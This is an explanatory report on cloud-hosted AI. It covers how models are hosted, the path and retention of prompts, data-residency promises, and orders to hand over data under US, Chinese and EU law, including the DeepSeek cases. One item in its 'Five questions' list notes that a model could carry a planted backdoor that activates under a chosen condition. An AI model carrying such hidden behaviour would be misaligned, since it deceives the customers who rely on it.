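# Jurisdiction, data access and backdoor risks in cloud-hosted AI

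## Where an AI system and its data sit in the cloud

Cloud-hosted AI is AI that an organisation uses over a network, on computers that another company owns and runs. A bank might send customers' letters to a language model to be summarised, and a hospital might rent servers to run a model it chose itself. Both give up some control over the machines, and therefore over the data and sometimes the model. How much they give up depends on which company operates each machine, what country the machine is in, and what the company keeps afterwards.

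The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on a proposed EU law, describes cloud computing as computing resources that a provider supplies over the network on demand. It follows the EU's cybersecurity agency in sorting cloud services into three levels by what the customer gets. At the infrastructure level, the customer rents processing, storage or networking, such as a virtual machine on which it installs its own operating system. At the platform level, it gets tools for running its own applications, and at the application level, it gets finished software such as videoconferencing. AI is available at all three levels, for example as a rented server with AI chips at the infrastructure level, a model that programmers call from their own software at the platform level, and a ready-made assistant in an office suite at the application level.

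### Training, weights and inference

A language model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by training the model on a huge body of text. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction of each next fragment of text with the real one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as an insurer's past enquiries paired with good replies. Inference is running the finished model on an input (the prompt) to get an output.

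Training a large model takes high-performance computing. According to the European Parliament briefing, inference takes less, and small language models run on ordinary computers, but large ones need powerful servers, which many organisations prefer to rent.

Inference does not change a model's weights. Microsoft calls the models it hosts "stateless", meaning that they store no prompts or outputs. A customer's text can therefore become part of a model only if someone later trains the model on it. A promise not to train on customer data rules this out, but does not limit what the provider stores outside the model.

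Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private, while others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a suitable machine.

### Three ways to host a model

Some AI developers run the models they train and sell access through their own API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends inputs through the API to the model, which stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI sells access to its GPT models this way, and Anthropic to its Claude models.

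The large cloud companies offer an alternative, which is a catalogue of models, many from other developers, that they run in their own data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its catalogue Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* guide, once a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns, one for each developer in each AWS Region (a group of data centres in one area). The developer cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see prompts, outputs or logs. Microsoft similarly commits that the OpenAI models it sells through its own catalogue, Foundry, run in Microsoft's environment and do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates.

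A customer can also run an open-weight model itself, on rented or owned machines. In one version, which Microsoft calls managed compute, the cloud company places the weights on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. No model service handles the prompts, but the cloud company still owns the hardware, and the customer takes on more of the security work. Microsoft scans the software packages of the models it sells directly for flaws that could leak data, but it does not scan every model in the catalogue.

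Customers don't have to run open-weight models themselves. Google Cloud, for example, serves DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models from its own platform, and customers who use them there never handle the weights. The cloud company that bills the customer also may not be the one that handles the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* guide distinguishes several products that deliver Claude through another company's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the Google Cloud version that Google manages, the cloud company is the "data processor", the European legal term for a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Microsoft Foundry, and the Google Cloud version that Anthropic manages. Approving "Claude on AWS" therefore leaves open whether Amazon or Anthropic will hold the prompts.

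### The path of one prompt

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer in Lyon asks an AI assistant whether a policy covers a burst pipe. The assistant is the insurer's own software, and it calls a model through an API.

Before sending the prompt, the insurer's software searches for relevant documents. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. It finds the policy wording and two earlier claims and adds them to the prompt, which now contains much more than the handler typed. At this point only the insurer has a readable copy, unless it keeps its document index with the provider, in which case the provider has one too.

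Encryption in transit protects a prompt until it reaches the gateway, the server that receives requests. For its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt prompts inside the chosen region, so a subcontractor's machine briefly holds the readable text. Google's "global" addresses decrypt prompts as close to the user as possible, so an employee travelling in Singapore would probably have prompts decrypted in or near Singapore.

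A safety filter comes next. Microsoft's checks prompts and outputs in real time for harmful content and stores neither in the filter models. The model then runs, and both it and the filter need the text in usable form, so the company operating the servers holds a readable copy in memory for as long as the computation lasts. (Special hardware, called confidential computing, aims to narrow this exposure.)

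Providers cache the intermediate numbers that a model computes from the opening of a prompt, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for later prompts that begin the same way. These numbers are not text, but they are derived from the prompt's text. OpenAI may keep them encrypted for up to 24 hours on the machines that ran the model. Anthropic holds them in memory and deletes them promptly when the cache expires. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* guide describes two caches for Gemini models, one in memory and one in durable storage, both on by default for the models that support them.

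Copies can remain after the answer reaches Lyon. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it. It separately stores the data a feature needs to work, which it calls application state. A plain request may need none. Uploaded files, document indexes and fine-tuning jobs stay until the customer deletes them.

A person may read the text during abuse review. At Microsoft, software, including other language models, reviews the text first and may select a sample of suspicious prompts. Authorised employees can then open flagged items one request at a time, from locked-down workstations and with a manager's approval. AWS keeps human review inside AWS and does not pass the content to the model's developer, though some developers require such a review for access to their models.

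Data also sits in backups. Storage systems normally duplicate what they hold, so there may be several copies of every stored log or file. Deletion can also lag. For example, OpenAI removes objects from its older Assistants API 30 days after the customer deletes them. The retention periods that providers publish for logs and files may not apply to backups, so a customer who needs the backup retention period should ask for it in the contract.

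### The data at stake

An organisation that uses AI in the cloud may place five kinds of data there, and each behaves differently. The Lyon prompt is an example of one kind.

- Training and fine-tuning sets are often the most concentrated collection of sensitive records, since somebody chose them for being typical of the business.
- Prompts and outputs arrive continuously, and staff write them with little thought of who else may read them.
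- Retrieved documents and their embeddings can amount to a second copy of the company's archive. With Microsoft's "on your data" feature the documents stay in the store that the customer designates and the service makes no duplicate. With a provider-hosted index, the provider stores them.
- Logs hold content as well as metadata, such as account names, times and volumes.
- Weights matter when the customer has fine-tuned a model, since they carry what the model learned from the customer's records. Microsoft reserves such a model for the customer who made it and encrypts it in storage, except while it is deployed for use.

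Some content falls outside these categories. Programmers can give a model a schema, a template that fixes the form of its answer. OpenAI counts schemas as "system data", which its regional commitments do not cover. Anthropic caches them separately from messages for up to 24 hours after last use, and tells healthcare customers to keep patient information out of them. AWS warns against putting confidential details into tags and name fields because their contents may end up in billing or diagnostic logs.

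### Storage, processing and support staff

Data residency is a provider's commitment to store or process data in a particular country or region. It differs from jurisdiction, which is a state's legal power over a company or its property and can extend to data held abroad.

A cloud-hosted AI system can store data in one place and run the model in another. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* uses "data residency" for the place where prompts, outputs and histories are stored, and "inference residency" for the place where the model runs. OpenAI makes the same distinction for the business versions of ChatGPT, but offers inference residency to only some of the customers who have data residency. A third location, rarely reflected in product names, is that of the people who can access the data remotely. In *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services*,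 Microsoft acknowledges that when its staff outside Europe view data stored in Europe, European privacy law treats this as a transfer, even though the data never leave the European data centre.

To assess a claim such as "our data stay in the EU", a customer needs to know where the provider stores the data, where the model runs, and where the staff with access are located.

### What the providers promise

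The big providers have largely similar policies on training with customer data. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic does not train on retained data without express permission, and Microsoft gives the same assurance for the models it sells through Foundry. Location varies much more between providers, and the table shows the position in autumn 2026.

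| Service | Where the provider stores data | Where the model may run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | In one of ten regions, for approved customers | Inside the region for the US and Europe, and for a few models in the United Arab Emirates; possibly elsewhere for the other seven |
| Anthropic's *Data residency* settings for the Claude API | United States only | Anywhere by default; US only on request |
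| Microsoft Foundry | In the geography the customer chose | In that geography, in a wider "data zone" such as the EU, or anywhere, by deployment type |
| AWS Bedrock | In the Region where the request starts, apart from copies kept for abuse detection | In one Region, in a geography such as the EU, or worldwide, by routing option |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | In the location the customer chose | In a country or wider region, or anywhere for "global" addresses |

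If a British customer picks OpenAI's United Kingdom region, OpenAI stores their content in the UK but may process it, and store it temporarily, elsewhere. A European customer who wants Claude to run only inside the EU can't arrange that through Anthropic's own API and has to check whether a cloud platform offers it. Anthropic charges 10% extra to keep inference in the US, and OpenAI charges 10% extra at its regional addresses for eligible models released since March 2026.

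Providers' data residency commitments have many exclusions. OpenAI's doesn't cover account data, usage statistics, billing information, support requests or anything a third party's tool receives. Anthropic notes that a connected service such as Slack or Google Drive processes data on its own infrastructure, wherever that is. Microsoft excludes previews and free trials from its European commitment, and warns that network routing may occasionally take traffic outside Europe.

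In an earlier version of its *Geographic cross-Region inference* guide, AWS told customers that their data was stored only in the Region where the request began, even if the prompt was processed in another. AWS later added that when it keeps prompts for abuse detection, it stores them in the Region that processed them. A company that confined storage to Frankfurt could therefore have 30 days of prompts stored in another EU country. This is probably harmless under EU privacy law, but it would break a rule that data must stay in Germany.

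Of the promises providers make, those about data retention have changed fastest. The strongest is zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses once it has returned the answer. Providers grant it on application, and it has exceptions. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, features that need to store data still do so. For example, if a programmer at a zero-retention customer uploads a file through Anthropic's file service, the system accepts the file and keeps it. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under zero retention. On Bedrock, switching off the "store" option does not guarantee zero retention, because AWS may still hold the data for safety review in a form that the customer cannot retrieve. A separate setting controls whether AWS does this.

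The most capable models come with weaker privacy terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began designating certain releases as "Covered Models", for which it requires at least 30 days' data retention on every platform that sells them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy says this is because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The list now includes Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest generally available model. Eligible customers can get a temporary, revocable exemption for internal business use while Anthropic introduces a scheme that keeps the monitoring data in storage the customer controls.

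Who holds those 30 days of prompts again depends on the route, and the answer for Bedrock has changed. When AWS put Claude Fable 5 on sale, it described a setting that let Bedrock keep prompts and share them with the model's developer. By November, under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy, AWS kept all traffic for that model for up to 30 days and shared none of it. A buyer's record of the arrangement from June was therefore wrong by the end of the year, even for the same model on the same cloud.

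OpenAI took a different approach in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep zero retention available and previewed automated checks that look for patterns across requests without giving staff access to the text. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because the law requires providers to report such material. In its developer documentation, however, OpenAI reserves the right, on written notice, to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. In cases of suspected severe risk, its staff may then read flagged content. A buyer should give more weight to the documentation than to the announcement, because it sets out how OpenAI may depart from its promise.

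Newer models may not be available in every cloud region at first. Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions* lists one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, that European users can reach only through the global region. An administrator who enables it has to accept a warning that traffic will go there. An organisation that has chosen its region carefully can therefore lose the benefit of that choice when it uses a newer model.

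Nearly all of this information comes from the companies' own statements, and customers can check little of it. Anthropic includes a field in each response that gives the location where inference ran. Azure shows the "ContentLogging" setting as "false" once storage for abuse monitoring is off. Both help customers catch a misconfiguration, but they come from the provider's own software and would not reveal whether that software was reporting wrongly.

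### Frankfurt, Virginia and a support engineer

When European capacity runs short, Microsoft may run the model behind its Copilot assistant in the United States, Canada or Australia for European customers, under an option called flex routing. If a German manufacturer stores its documents in a Frankfurt data centre, for example, a server in Virginia might summarise one of its contracts. The stored documents do not move, though some pseudonymised data (records with names replaced by codes) may be stored outside Europe. Flex routing is on by default for eligible European customers whose accounts date from after 25 March 2026. An administrator can turn it off, and the model then runs only in Europe, even at peak times.

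When something breaks that automated tools cannot repair, an engineer in Asia may open the affected data remotely. Microsoft describes such access as rare and limits it to the task and the time needed, with no lasting copy at the engineer's end. Customers can also switch on Customer Lockbox, which for many services prevents staff from seeing customer data without the customer's explicit approval. Records of the repair now mostly stay in Europe because Microsoft moved the storage of support logs and case notes there in February 2025, although certain Azure services need an extra step from the customer (Microsoft, 2025).

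The manufacturer's data are stored in Germany, but they were processed in America for some seconds and appeared on a screen in Asia. Microsoft has kept its storage commitment throughout. A works council that was told "the data stay in Frankfurt" would still have reason to feel misled, because that statement left out America and Asia. The manufacturer can prevent the processing in America with one setting and require its own approval before the engineer gets access. It cannot remove the need for remote repair, and it may wait longer for a fix if it refuses access.

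### Five questions

Moving a server to another country answers some worries about cloud-hosted AI and leaves others where they were. An organisation has five separate things to find out:

1. Where do the data sit, counting storage, processing and the staff who can open them?
2. Who can read them, at each step from gateway to backup?
3. Whom can a government order to disclose them? The company that holds a readable copy is the obvious target, and its home country may count for more than the location of its servers.
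4. Who can stop the service? With an API the provider can withdraw the model itself. A customer that holds a copy of the weights can move to other machines.
5. Does the model behave as claimed? A provider could serve a different model from the one it advertises, and a model could carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted and that appears only under a chosen condition. Neither depends on where the server stands.

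## Orders to hand over data under United States law

American law lets the government order a company to hand over data that it holds for its customers. Two laws matter most for cloud-hosted AI. Criminal investigators use the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress extended in 2018 through the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). Intelligence agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 expired in June 2026, although collection under it continues. Under both laws, the government sends its orders to the provider, so an insurer in Lyon gains little legal protection from either by choosing an American company's data centre in Paris.

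### The Microsoft Ireland case

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails stored in Dublin. In December 2013 a judge in New York, as part of a drugs investigation, issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails from its Irish data centre. The district court held it in contempt.

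Microsoft treated the warrant as permission to search a place, and American warrants have no force in Ireland. The government compared the warrant to a subpoena, which requires a company in the United States to produce the documents it controls, even those it stores abroad. The government argued that email providers had long responded to warrants in the same way.

Microsoft won on appeal in 2016. In *Microsoft v. U.S.*, Circuit Judge Susan Carney reasoned that the 1986 Act protects users' privacy, that the invasion of privacy would happen where Microsoft seized the emails, and that Congress had not indicated that these warrants should apply abroad. The Supreme Court took the case, but Congress changed the law in March 2018 before the justices ruled. The government obtained a new warrant under the changed law, and the Court declared the original dispute moot.

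### What the CLOUD Act changed

Section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code settled the matter by requiring providers to preserve, back up or disclose communications and records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States. It did not create a new kind of warrant or lower the standard of proof, but it removed the argument Microsoft had won with, that a warrant did not reach data stored abroad.

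A company can have "control" of data that it does not possess. American courts generally ask whether the company has the legal right to obtain the data, and some ask only whether it could obtain them in practice. An American parent may therefore have to produce data that its European subsidiary holds, depending on how the group is organised.

The Act's second part, which people often confuse with the first, lets the United States sign executive agreements with other governments. The Justice Department's *Resources for Providers Receiving Legal Process Subject to a CLOUD Act Agreement* explains that such an agreement removes legal restrictions so that a provider in one country can answer qualifying orders from the other. The department's *CLOUD Act Resources* page presents this as help for foreign police, who often need evidence from American companies and otherwise have to rely on slow requests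 between governments. American prosecutors don't need an agreement to use § 2713, so a warrant can cover data in Paris even though France has no such agreement.

### Warrants, court orders and subpoenas

The kind of legal process an investigator needs depends on the data sought. When someone uses a hosted model, the typed question, attached documents and answer would be content, while the account name, time and network address would be records. The main tools are in § 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*.

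| Tool | What it takes | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | A judge finds probable cause | Content and records |
| Court order under § 2703(d) | A judge sees specific facts showing that the material is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation | Records; on the statute's wording, some stored content too, with notice to the customer |
| Subpoena | An agency, grand jury or trial court issues it | Name, address, session times, network address and payment details; on the statute's wording, some stored content too, with notice |
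| Preservation request | A government body asks | Nothing yet, but the provider must keep what it has for 90 days, and for 90 more if asked again |

The statutory wording on stored content dates from 1986 and sets a weaker standard than current practice. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and the large providers have since generally insisted on a warrant before handing over content.

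A customer may never learn of an order for its data. The government need not notify a customer when it obtains records, or when it obtains content with a warrant, and a court can forbid the provider to mention the order. A provider that complies with valid legal process is immune from lawsuits over the disclosure. A provider that wrongly refuses has no comparable protection, and Microsoft, for example, was held in contempt.

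### Is a hosted model a "remote computing service"?

The duty in § 2713 applies to companies that provide an electronic communication service, such as email, or a remote computing service. The U.S. Code defines a remote computing service as computer storage or processing offered to the public over an electronic communications system. Congress wrote that definition in 1986 with data-processing bureaus in mind, and it doesn't mention AI.

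An inference API fits the statutory definition well. Customers send text over a network for the provider's computers to process, and anyone with a payment card can usually open an account. The statute also covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent, which fairly describes a model's answer. The same reasoning applies to a company that rents out servers on which customers run open-weight models. It does not apply to a model that a bank runs on its own machines for its own staff, because the bank does not offer that service to the public.

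The part of § 2703 on remote computing protects content only if the provider holds it "solely" to supply storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services. A provider that trains on consumers' chats arguably fails that test. The case is harder for a provider that keeps prompts to look for misuse, because abuse monitoring could count as either part of the processing service or a separate service.

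The narrow reading could leave customers with less protection, however. If the Act's rules on content did not cover an AI service, investigators could use ordinary subpoenas and search warrants. The subpoena rule that the government cited against Microsoft, which requires a company to produce data it controls wherever the data is stored, would then apply without the Act's extra protections. Investigators have already sought evidence from chatbots. In October 2025, Forbes reported on a federal warrant, the first known of its kind, that ordered OpenAI to hand over a ChatGPT user's data in a child-abuse investigation.

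### Contesting an order

The CLOUD Act lets providers object that an order would make them break foreign law. Under § 2703(h), a provider can ask the court to cancel or modify a demand for content if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a "US person" nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A company incorporated in the United States counts as a US person, so a provider could object on this basis to a demand for a British insurer's data, but not for data belonging to the insurer's Delaware subsidiary.

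The provider has 14 days from receiving the order to file a motion to cancel or modify it, unless the government agrees to more time or the court grants it. While the motion is pending, the provider must preserve the data but usually need not produce them. The court can cancel or modify the order only if it finds that disclosure would break the foreign law, that the customer is a foreigner living abroad, and that the interests of justice favour the change. In assessing the interests of justice, the judge weighs factors including the importance of the evidence, the penalties the provider would face abroad, the customer's links to the United States, and whether investigators could get the material in a less damaging way.

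Few countries qualify. A government needs an executive agreement in force with the United States, and its own law must give providers similar chances to object. In August 2026, the Justice Department's page had the text of only two agreements, with the United Kingdom and Australia. The British agreement took effect in October 2022, according to the Justice Department's *Landmark U.S.-UK Data Access Agreement Enters into Force*, and the Australian one on 30 January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The page's newest item on the European Union was the resumption of negotiations in March 2023. In *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, the Washington think tank CSIS observed that the British and Australian agreements were relatively easy to reach.

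A provider serving the Lyon insurer therefore can't use § 2703(h), even if French or EU law forbids the disclosure. It can still ask the judge to take foreign law into account under judge-made principles of comity (the respect that courts give to other countries' laws), which Congress expressly left in place. This gives the provider little assurance, because the Supreme Court said in *Aérospatiale*, a 1987 case about a French law against handing over evidence, that such a law does not take away an American court's power to order production.

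Under § 2703(h), only the provider can file the motion. The insurer therefore depends on the provider being willing to pay for a challenge, and it may not learn about the order. A contract can commit the provider to challenge orders and to notify the insurer where the law allows.

### Section 702 and the companies it binds

Section 702 allows intelligence agencies to target non-US persons whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States, to acquire foreign intelligence. The target need not be suspected of a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets, limit what they keep and search the results. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the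 certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government then sends directives to providers, who must help.

Unlike a judge issuing a criminal warrant, the judges in this scheme approve procedures rather than each target. Agencies pick targets by identifiers such as an email address or phone number, and also collect what other people write to those targets.

The U.S. Code's list of companies that the government can direct includes telecoms carriers, email and messaging services, other communication services with access to people's messages, and remote computing services. It defines remote computing services as the Stored Communications Act does, so an AI provider that falls under one law very probably falls under the other.

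In April 2024 Congress widened the group of companies that can receive a directive, after the surveillance courts ruled that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, was outside the definition. The group now includes any other service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Civil liberties groups objected that the words could cover a landlord or a cleaning firm. The Justice Department promised to apply them only to the type of company in the court case, but that promise is not in the statute. For AI, the change matters most where one firm runs the model and another houses the servers. Before the change, the second firm might have escaped a directive. A European AI company that rents space in an American data centre should now assume that the data centre's operator could receive one.

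### The lapse and the defence bill

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to extend it. Collection continued because the law's transition rules keep existing authorisations and directives in force until they run out. Lawmakers and congressional aides say that the court gave its latest one-year approval in March 2026. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that this approval expires on 17 March 2027.

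By the Congressional Research Service's account, providers have a weak case for resisting now, though some commentators have suggested that they might. The transition rules also preserve providers' immunity from lawsuits, and the surveillance court can still hold a provider in contempt. In 2008, after a predecessor of Section 702 expired, the same court enforced a directive that the government had issued before the expiry.

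In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge names Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner as the leading Democrats in favour, and Senator Ron Wyden as the main opponent of renewal without major reform. Supporters want the law restored before the new Congress sits, and one Republican senator spoke of attaching it to the annual defence bill. That route had run into trouble by the second week of December, and renewal was still unsettled. *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) reports that House and Senate negotiators failed to agree on a compromise and the chambers produced different versions of the defence bill.

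The most prominent debate in Congress is over whether to require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, points out that this requirement would not help users abroad. The expiry of Section 702 would help them more. After March 2027, the government would generally have to apply to the court for each target separately and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which most foreign businesses are not. However, two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

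### From "US provider" to "US access"

Opponents of American clouds often argue that a US provider means US access. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The provider is subject to American jurisdiction.
2. It possesses or controls the data.
3. The data exist, in a form someone can read, when the government asks.
4. An American authority has legal grounds for an order.
5. The provider complies, or fights and loses.

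The first premise holds for every company headquartered in the United States. It can also hold for a European provider with substantial business there, and § 2703(h) expressly mentions foreign services that receive American orders. The nationality of the company that trained the model is irrelevant. If a French hosting company with no American presence runs Meta's open-weight model Llama in France, a US court has no provider it can order to hand over data.

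Whether the second premise holds depends on how the model is hosted. Investigators would have to go to Amazon for prompts sent through Amazon Bedrock, because the model's developer has no access to them. They would go to the developer for prompts sent to its own API.

Customers have the most influence over the third. Under zero data retention, a later warrant would yield little unless one of the exceptions applies. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider can hand over only encrypted text. Neither measure protects text while the model is processing it, because the model needs readable text. A criminal warrant for stored data does not capture text at that stage, but a Section 702 directive might, because it can require continuing help. In principle, it could oblige a provider to copy a target's prompts as they arrive. It is not publicly known whether the government has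 ever demanded this of an AI company.

The fourth premise is false for most customers most of the time. For example, an insurer that nobody suspects of anything, and that has no dealings of interest to an intelligence agency, gives the government no grounds for an order. The fifth premise is usually true once an order is valid, because the ways to object are limited.

The argument proves that the United States can obtain a foreign customer's data from a US provider in many ordinary arrangements, but not that anyone is reading the data. Storing the data in Europe does not by itself affect any of the five premises.

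### How often it happens

Providers reply that orders are targeted, that courts supervise them, and that they rarely affect foreign businesses. For criminal investigations, published figures support these claims. AWS stated in 2025 that since 2020, when it began reporting the statistic, no request had led it to disclose to the US government any business or government content stored outside the United States. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user information or content in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts, at a time when it had hundreds of millions of users. In 2017, the Justice Department also advised prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself before going to its cloud provider, unless doing so would harm the investigation.

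OpenAI's numbers are two years old, and ChatGPT now has many more users and business customers. All the numbers also come from the providers themselves, although a company that lied about them would risk a great deal.

The reply is much weaker for intelligence gathering. American law allows companies to publish the number of national-security demands they receive only in broad bands, such as 0 to 249, so outsiders can't tell whether a company received none or 200. The official count is of targets, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimated 349,823 of them under Section 702 in 2025, according to the anoni.net article, which cites ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). ODNI also noted that the number had risen, as in previous years.

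About 350,000 targets is a tiny fraction of the billions of people who live outside the United States, so the programme is targeted in that sense. But the total does not separate businesses from individuals, and one target can be an organisation with many members. The count also leaves out people who merely wrote to a target, and it does not show how many AI accounts the agencies have reached. According to the anoni.net article, the government says Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing, so agencies use the power heavily on the subjects they care about.

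Court supervision also differs between the two laws. In a criminal case, a judge reviews the facts about the particular account, while under Section 702 a judge reviews the rules for choosing accounts. The FBI can also demand certain customer records through national security letters, which don't need a judge's approval in advance.

A regional insurer can reasonably treat disclosure to the US government as unlikely. The figures that support this are less reassuring for a foreign ministry, an arms manufacturer or a bank with clients under US sanctions, because they describe criminal cases and the main risk to these customers is intelligence collection.

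### A lawsuit that stopped deletion

The broadest American order yet to affect AI data came from a private lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

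The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT, the Team version for small businesses, and the API. OpenAI had to preserve the material, but the publishers did not get to read all of it. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection in June.

The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. In a separate order, which Judge Stein upheld in January 2026, the court required OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million older ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

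If the Lyon insurer had used the ordinary API that summer, OpenAI would have kept its prompts long past the usual 30 days, even though no government had asked for them and nobody suspected the insurer of wrongdoing. OpenAI did not break its promise, because the 30-day limit has an exception for legal requirements. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention.

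## Orders to hand over data under Chinese, British and EU law

An organisation that avoids American providers comes under another country's laws instead. China, Britain and the European Union all let officials order a company to hand over customers' data or help them access it. The laws differ most in who must approve an order and whether anyone outside government learns of it.

### China's intelligence and data laws

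Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Du and Yu (2020) write in *China Laws Portal* that intelligence agencies may require any relevant organisation or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation". The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes the law as partly a codification of existing practice, so Chinese companies had probably received such requests before 2017.

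Article 35 of China's 2021 Data Security Law allows police and state-security bodies to obtain data to protect national security or investigate crime. They must first complete "strict approval formalities", and the organisations concerned must cooperate. The article leaves those formalities to other state rules and does not mention a court (China Daily, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, English text, 2021).

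Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official consent. Clifford Chance (2021) put the maximum fine at 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data* (2021) noted that the law did not explain how to apply for consent or whether the ban covered private lawsuits. A French court seeking chat logs from a Chinese provider would therefore need Beijing's permission, while Chinese police would need only domestic approval.

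Critics read Article 7 as obliging any Chinese company to spy on request. Others point to the words "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect human rights. In February 2025, after several governments had restricted DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry said it had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. That assurance doesn't help foreign customers much, because it doesn't cover lawful demands, which are the ones they have reason to fear. The critics are right that the power exists, but how often the agencies use it on foreign customers' data is unknown, because China publishes no count and companies must keep requests secret.

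Article 7 applies to organisations wherever their servers are. If a Chinese cloud company runs a data centre in Frankfurt, Chinese officials could press the parent company to hand over data held there, much as an American court can order an American parent to produce data it controls. No public case shows how such a demand would be resolved.

### DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, offers a chatbot and an API, and also publishes its models' weights. A European host can run those weights without sending any prompts to China, so what follows concerns only DeepSeek's own chatbot and API.

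In its privacy policy, updated in February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) tells users of its apps and website that it will "directly collect, process and store" their personal data in China. It keeps what they type for as long as they have an account, and may share data with public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. A Chinese agency with a lawful demand would therefore be dealing with a company that is under its jurisdiction and holds the data in readable form.

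The policy does not cover people who use other companies' products built on DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek treats the developer of such a product as responsible for informing its users. If the insurer in Lyon built its claims assistant on DeepSeek's API, the insurer would have to tell policyholders where their letters were going.

Data may have had a second route to the Chinese state. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that could send some login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company barred from operating in the United States. This finding shows only that a transfer was possible.

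Data protection authorities responded quickly in 2025, with mixed results. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, counts investigations in 13 European jurisdictions.

- In Italy, DeepSeek told the authority that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and imposed a ban within 72 hours. The ban was still in force a year later.
- The South Korean authority found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company in the ByteDance group. DeepSeek suspended new downloads, blocked those transfers, let users opt out of training, and was back within ten weeks.
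- Berlin's commissioner concluded in June 2025 that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring personal data to China, where European users had no adequate protection from access by the authorities. She asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores. Both declined.

Christakis doubts the Berlin reasoning. European law has special rules for "transfers", in which someone in Europe sends personal data to a recipient abroad. DeepSeek collects chats directly from users, and guidelines from the EU's data protection board give an almost identical case as an example of something that is not a transfer. DeepSeek would still have to meet the law's other requirements, including a legal basis and adequate security. The objection would not help the Lyon insurer, which would itself be sending policyholders' data to a company in China.

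The three authorities' decisions concerned consent, transparency and the risk of access, and none depended on evidence that Chinese officials had read anyone's chats. By early 2026 DeepSeek had appointed a representative in the EU, but it offered no European storage and had disclosed nothing about access by Chinese authorities. According to Christakis's figures, worldwide downloads rose by 960% during the months of greatest regulatory pressure.

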